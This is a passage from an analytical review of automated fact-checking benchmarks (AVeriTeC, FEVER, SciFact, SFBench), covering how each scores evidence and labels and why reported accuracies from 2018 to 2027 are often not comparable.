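AVeriTeC is closer to the work of fact-checkers. Its 4,568 claims come from fact-checks by 50 organisations, and each includes details of who made it, when and where. Annotators broke each check into questions, answered them from web pages, and wrote a short justification of how the answers lead to the verdict. The four possible verdicts are Supported, Refuted, Not Enough Evidence, and Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking.

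The evidence has to predate the claim, which excludes the fact-checker's own article and so addresses Glockner and colleagues' second requirement. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used several rounds of annotation to catch claims that made no sense out of context and evidence that was insufficient. Their annotator agreement, a kappa of 0.619, is slightly below FEVER's and below the 0.67 that the Stanford textbook treats as the minimum for fair agreement.

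Anyone can search the live web for evidence, but search results change from day to day, so the organisers also provide a store of about 1,000 web articles per claim. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) covers the first competition on the dataset, in which several teams put search results in a language model's prompt and asked it for a verdict. To limit the computing resources used, the second competition, in 2025, required systems to use models with open weights, at most 23 GB of graphics memory and no more than a minute per claim.

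The label for conflicting evidence has been hard for every system. Usmanova and colleagues ran eleven methods on AVeriTeC, including the two best systems from the 2025 competition, and none had an F1 above 0.22 for this label. Part of the difficulty is that the label covers both sources that disagree and claims that select unfairly from sources that agree, and learning to recognise the first helps little with the second.

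The labels are also unbalanced, with about 60% of claims Refuted. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o with no evidence labelled 53.2% of the development claims correctly, fewer than if it had labelled every claim Refuted. HerO, a system that retrieves evidence and uses Llama 3.1 70B, reached 75.2%.

### Comparing the text of the evidence

FEVER's scoring program compares page names and sentence numbers. This would not work for AVeriTeC, because two systems can find the same fact on different websites. AVeriTeC's scoring program instead compares the text of a system's questions and answers with the annotators', using METEOR, which measures how many words two texts share, allowing for different word endings and synonyms. The program matches each annotated question-answer pair with a different pair from the system and chooses the matches that give the highest total score.

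Suppose annotators recorded two question-answer pairs and a system returned three.

| Returned by the system | Similarity to annotated pair 1 | Similarity to annotated pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Matching A with pair 1 first, because it is the best single match, leaves only 0.15 for pair 2, for a total of 0.60. Matching B with pair 1 and A with pair 2 gives 0.70, an average of 0.35 over the two annotated pairs. This is above the 0.25 threshold, so the system earns the point for this claim if its label is also right. Unlike in FEVER, a system can earn the point with evidence that no annotator saw.

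But evidence scores higher on this measure when its wording is closer to the annotators'. Usmanova and colleagues compared AIC CTU, the winner of the 2025 competition, with the runner-up, SANCTUARY. SANCTUARY labelled more AVeriTeC claims correctly (70.9% against 60.6%) but had a lower joint score for label and evidence (0.220 against 0.536). If each system's two figures come from the same answers, SANCTUARY's evidence passed the threshold for about 31% of the claims it labelled correctly, and AIC CTU's for about 88%. SANCTUARY may have found worse evidence, or it may have found good evidence and phrased it less like the annotators.

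Two sentences can also share nearly all their words but state different facts, as in "The court dismissed the case in March" and "The court dismissed the case in May." *Ev2R* (2024) found that scores from prompting a language model to compare retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence agreed with people's ratings better than traditional measures did. This method has a different risk, since language models that judge relevance tend to accept text merely because it mentions the right things.

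### Scientific claims that no paper contains

SFBench addresses a problem that FEVER's and SciFact's builders did not have to consider in the same form. Costello and colleagues point out that most language models have almost certainly trained on all of Wikipedia, so a model can repeat a fact from memory instead of working out the answer. Models may be able to do the same with claims taken from published papers.

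They therefore recruited ten materials scientists to write new claims about lithium-ion batteries, aerospace alloys, superconductors and thin-film semiconductors. Experts rated whether a skilled team could achieve what each claim describes with today's knowledge and technology, on a scale from −2 (95% confident it is infeasible) to +2 (95% confident it is feasible). One claim is that alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum with a particular crystal structure have become superconducting at up to 5.18 K. The expert rated it −2. Three of the metals are magnetic at that temperature, and magnetism tends to break up the electron pairs that superconductivity depends on.

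The main score is quadratic weighted kappa, which treats near misses leniently:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the distance between the two ratings, so rating a +2 claim as +1 adds 1, while rating it −2 adds 16.

Two experts, one of them the claim's author, rated the feasibility of each claim, and their agreement (kappa) was initially 0.56. When one thought a claim feasible and the other did not, the author revised the wording, and sometimes the score, and the second expert rated it again. Kappa then reached 0.74. The revisions removed real ambiguity, but some authors changed their scores after seeing a colleague's, so 0.74 probably overstates how much two experts would agree independently.

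Costello and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 without web search. Each newer model scored higher, but all remained below the level of agreement among the experts. The models also had to explain their ratings. Experts graded the explanations for completeness and correctness, because there can be several valid explanations for why a claim is feasible or infeasible, and a program can't reliably compare them.

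SFBench's method is hard to extend. The experts found it much easier to write a subtle infeasible claim than a feasible one that was new, difficult and uncontroversial. They also struggled to judge claims outside their own narrow specialities. SFBench has no fixed corpus and does not ask systems to return evidence sentences, so it cannot replace SciFact as a test of finding evidence. Because the claims and their answers are public, later models may train on them.

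### FEVER scores since 2018

In 2018, Thorne and colleagues' baseline had a FEVER score of 31.87%. The winner of that year's competition, from the University of North Carolina, scored 64.21% on a harder test set. By the 2019 competition, DOMLIN had reached 68.46% on that test set.

In *BEVERS*, DeHaven and Scott (2023) reported the highest FEVER score and label accuracy of any system up to March 2023. They used the usual three stages with no new architecture and focused on tuning each stage. The same approach also gave the highest label accuracy on SciFact at the time. *CFEVER* (2024), which introduces a Chinese counterpart of FEVER, reports that BEVERS reached 80.24% label accuracy and 94.41% evidence recall on the original FEVER.

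Those two numbers are enough to place its FEVER score within a narrow range. The score can't exceed the label accuracy. If recall on the test set is also 94.41%, the system lacks complete evidence for 5.59% of the Supported and Refuted claims, which are two thirds of the total:

2/3 × 5.59 = 3.7 points

Even if BEVERS had labelled all those claims correctly, its FEVER score would be at least 80.24 − 3.7, or about 76.5%, so the score lies between 76.5% and 80.2%.

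Missing evidence limited the 2018 winner to a score of at most 80.6%, a loss of 19 points, while BEVERS loses fewer than four points that way. Nearly all of BEVERS's remaining errors are wrong labels, some of them caused by faults in the dataset. If 1.8% of the dataset's labels are wrong, the rate found in Thorne and colleagues' small check, they could account for about a tenth of BEVERS's labelling errors.

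BEVERS was less successful on the Chinese dataset. It found the right pages for more than 90% of claims but selected sentences less well, and its label accuracy was 69.73%.

### What the figures from 2026 measure

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.2% on FEVER for a program that detects unsupported statements by AI research agents. This looks like a gain of 15 points or more over BEVERS. The program divides documents into passages of 15 sentences and picks the five most relevant to a claim. An entailment model then accepts the claim if it is more than 99% confident that a passage supports it. Otherwise a larger language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, decides.

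Zhan and colleagues only needed to know whether a claim had support, so they merged Refuted and NEI into one label, "Unsupported". On a set with equal numbers of FEVER's three labels, a program that always answers "Unsupported" is right 66.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for one that always gives the same original label. Confusing Refuted with NEI also stops counting as an error. If a system labels 80 of 100 claims correctly and nine of its 20 mistakes confuse those two labels, the merger raises its accuracy from 80% to 89% with no change in its answers.

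The 95.2% accuracy also doesn't depend on returning the annotated sentences, which the FEVER score requires for every Supported or Refuted claim. Zhan and colleagues tried five search thresholds on FEVER itself and reported the highest accuracy.

Training on FEVER may also have helped, since FEVER is among the training sets listed in the entailment model's name. But on a subset of 659 claims, the language model alone was right 93.3% of the time and the full program 94.0%, so the entailment model mainly saved money. The program's 87.3% on SciFact-Open is harder to interpret. Zhan and colleagues describe that benchmark as 809 claims and 2,064 abstracts, but it has 279 claims and 500,000 abstracts. SciFact's training set has 809 claims, so they may have searched a much easier collection.

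Other recent results on FEVER are far below 95.2%. In *Stop or Clarify?* (2027), Dong, Li and colleagues studied when a system should stop searching, and tested methods on 19,998 development claims. Their own method, SEAC, estimates the risk of answering now and uses similar earlier cases to estimate the benefit of another search. It searches again only if the two together outweigh a fixed penalty. The table shows the share of claims that each of five methods labelled correctly, without scoring the evidence.

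| Method | SciFact | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| BEVERS, adapted | 31.3% | 50.8% |
| MiniCheck | 36.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no evidence | 45.3% | 55.6% |
| FACT-AUDIT | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| SEAC | 71.3% | 64.0% |

BEVERS fell from 80.24% to 50.8% because Dong and colleagues adapted the methods, where possible, to use the same search index and the same way of giving answers. This makes stopping rules easier to compare but removes much of the tuning that made BEVERS strong. The researchers warn that their scores are not comparable with those in the original papers. SEAC's 64.0% is close to the 2018 winner's 64.21%, but those scores are not directly comparable either, because the earlier one required correct evidence and came from a different set of claims.

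Scores on SciFact depend heavily on whether the system has to find the evidence itself. Usmanova and colleagues gave two Llama 3.1 models either abstracts from a word-matching search or the annotators' evidence. The annotators' evidence raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model by 19 points and that of the 70-billion-parameter model by 18. The researchers concluded that search is the main bottleneck.

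However, the search in that experiment was unusually weak. Its BM25 ranking had an nDCG@10 of 0.211 on SciFact, compared with 0.665 for BM25 in BEIR. The two studies count relevant abstracts differently, but that probably explains only part of the gap. The search results added only 0.3 points over giving the Llama models no evidence. SANCTUARY, which has a better search, labelled 70.2% of the claims correctly, 23 points above the larger Llama model with BM25. Perfect evidence would therefore add less over a good search. The oracle setting may also have revealed some labels, because NoInfo claims have no annotated evidence and a model could take its absence as a hint.

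A newer model's score can depend heavily on the labels it may use. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether a manuscript's references support its sentences. They gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra the annotated SciFact evidence and let it choose among four labels, including "Partially Supported". Accuracy was 91% if they counted that answer as Supported and 65% if they counted it as NEI. The 26-point difference means that at least 26% of the examples were claims that SciFact labels Supported but the model labeled "Partially Supported".

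SciFact's builders dropped a partial label and the partly supported claims because annotators disagreed about the label. A model allowed to use that label will still do so when an abstract doesn't quite match a claim. The 65% may therefore reflect a difference in strictness more than mistakes in reading.

Changing which claims are in the test has a similar effect. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.79 for Qwen3 8B on a mixture of SciFact and CliniFact, a dataset of clinical claims. The mixture leaves out SciFact's NoInfo claims, so all its NoInfo claims come from CliniFact, while all its contradicted claims come from SciFact. The model also received sentences from the right document. The score is useful for comparing Qwen with the other models in the study, but it isn't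 comparable to scores on SciFact alone.

### Answers from memory

In Dong and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 55.6% of FEVER claims correctly with no evidence, 22 points above guessing. On SciFact it reached 45.3%, only four points above always answering Supported. FEVER is probably easier to answer from memory because its claims concern well-known Wikipedia subjects. Some of the gain could also come from wording that reveals the label, and this test can't separate the two effects. The instructions also affect the result. When Chen and Li withheld the evidence, Qwen3-8B answered NEI to every FEVER claim in a small sample, so a model can fail to give an answer it could produce from memory.

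Larger models retain more from training. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck, keeping the prompt the same and varying the evidence. ClimateCheck pairs social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts.

| Evidence given to the model | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Results of one search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
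| Results of up to two searches | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| The annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

They attribute the 49-point gap between search results and annotators' evidence on AVeriTeC to poor search. The first row suggests a different problem with the test, because the model did almost as well with nothing to read as with perfect evidence. The difference is only four claims on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck, and samples this small can't show whether the model used the annotators' evidence or already knew the answers. Its 81% is about 20 points higher than it would get by always answering Refuted, so a habit of rejecting claims doesn't explain the score.

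The fall to 38.1% may partly come from the model correctly following its prompt, which is to answer "Not Enough Evidence" if the text doesn't settle the claim. When the search result was irrelevant, the model gave that answer and relied on the text over its own knowledge, as a verification system should. It lost points because the benchmark's label is based on better evidence.

AVeriTeC's rule that evidence must predate the claim only restricts what a system may search. A model trained on later web pages may already have had the fact-checker's verdict in its training data. Costello and colleagues note the same weakness in benchmarks that attach a cut-off date to each claim, because whoever runs the test has to make sure that the model has no information from after that date.

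Altering the evidence tests more directly whether a model uses it. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, collected fact-checking articles and used a language model to remove the sentences that revealed the verdict. Given these articles, Llama 3.1 8B judged 80% of false English claims correctly. Shah then changed details in the sentences most relevant to the claim, up to 70% of the text, and accuracy fell to 16.84%. Deleting the most relevant sentences reduced accuracy less, to 55.79% with 40% deleted.

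Shah treats the drop as a lack of robustness, which it is for anyone who wants to catch misinformation. The drop also shows that the model was mostly following the text, since the claims were equally false before and after the edits. FEVER's labels depend only on how a claim relates to its evidence, so by that standard the model should accept a claim that the edited text supports. VitaminC's paired revisions apply the same standard directly. Qwen3-8B's 84% on the pairs that differ only in a number is better evidence that it reads the text than accuracy on FEVER would be, because memory can supply only one of the two opposite answers.
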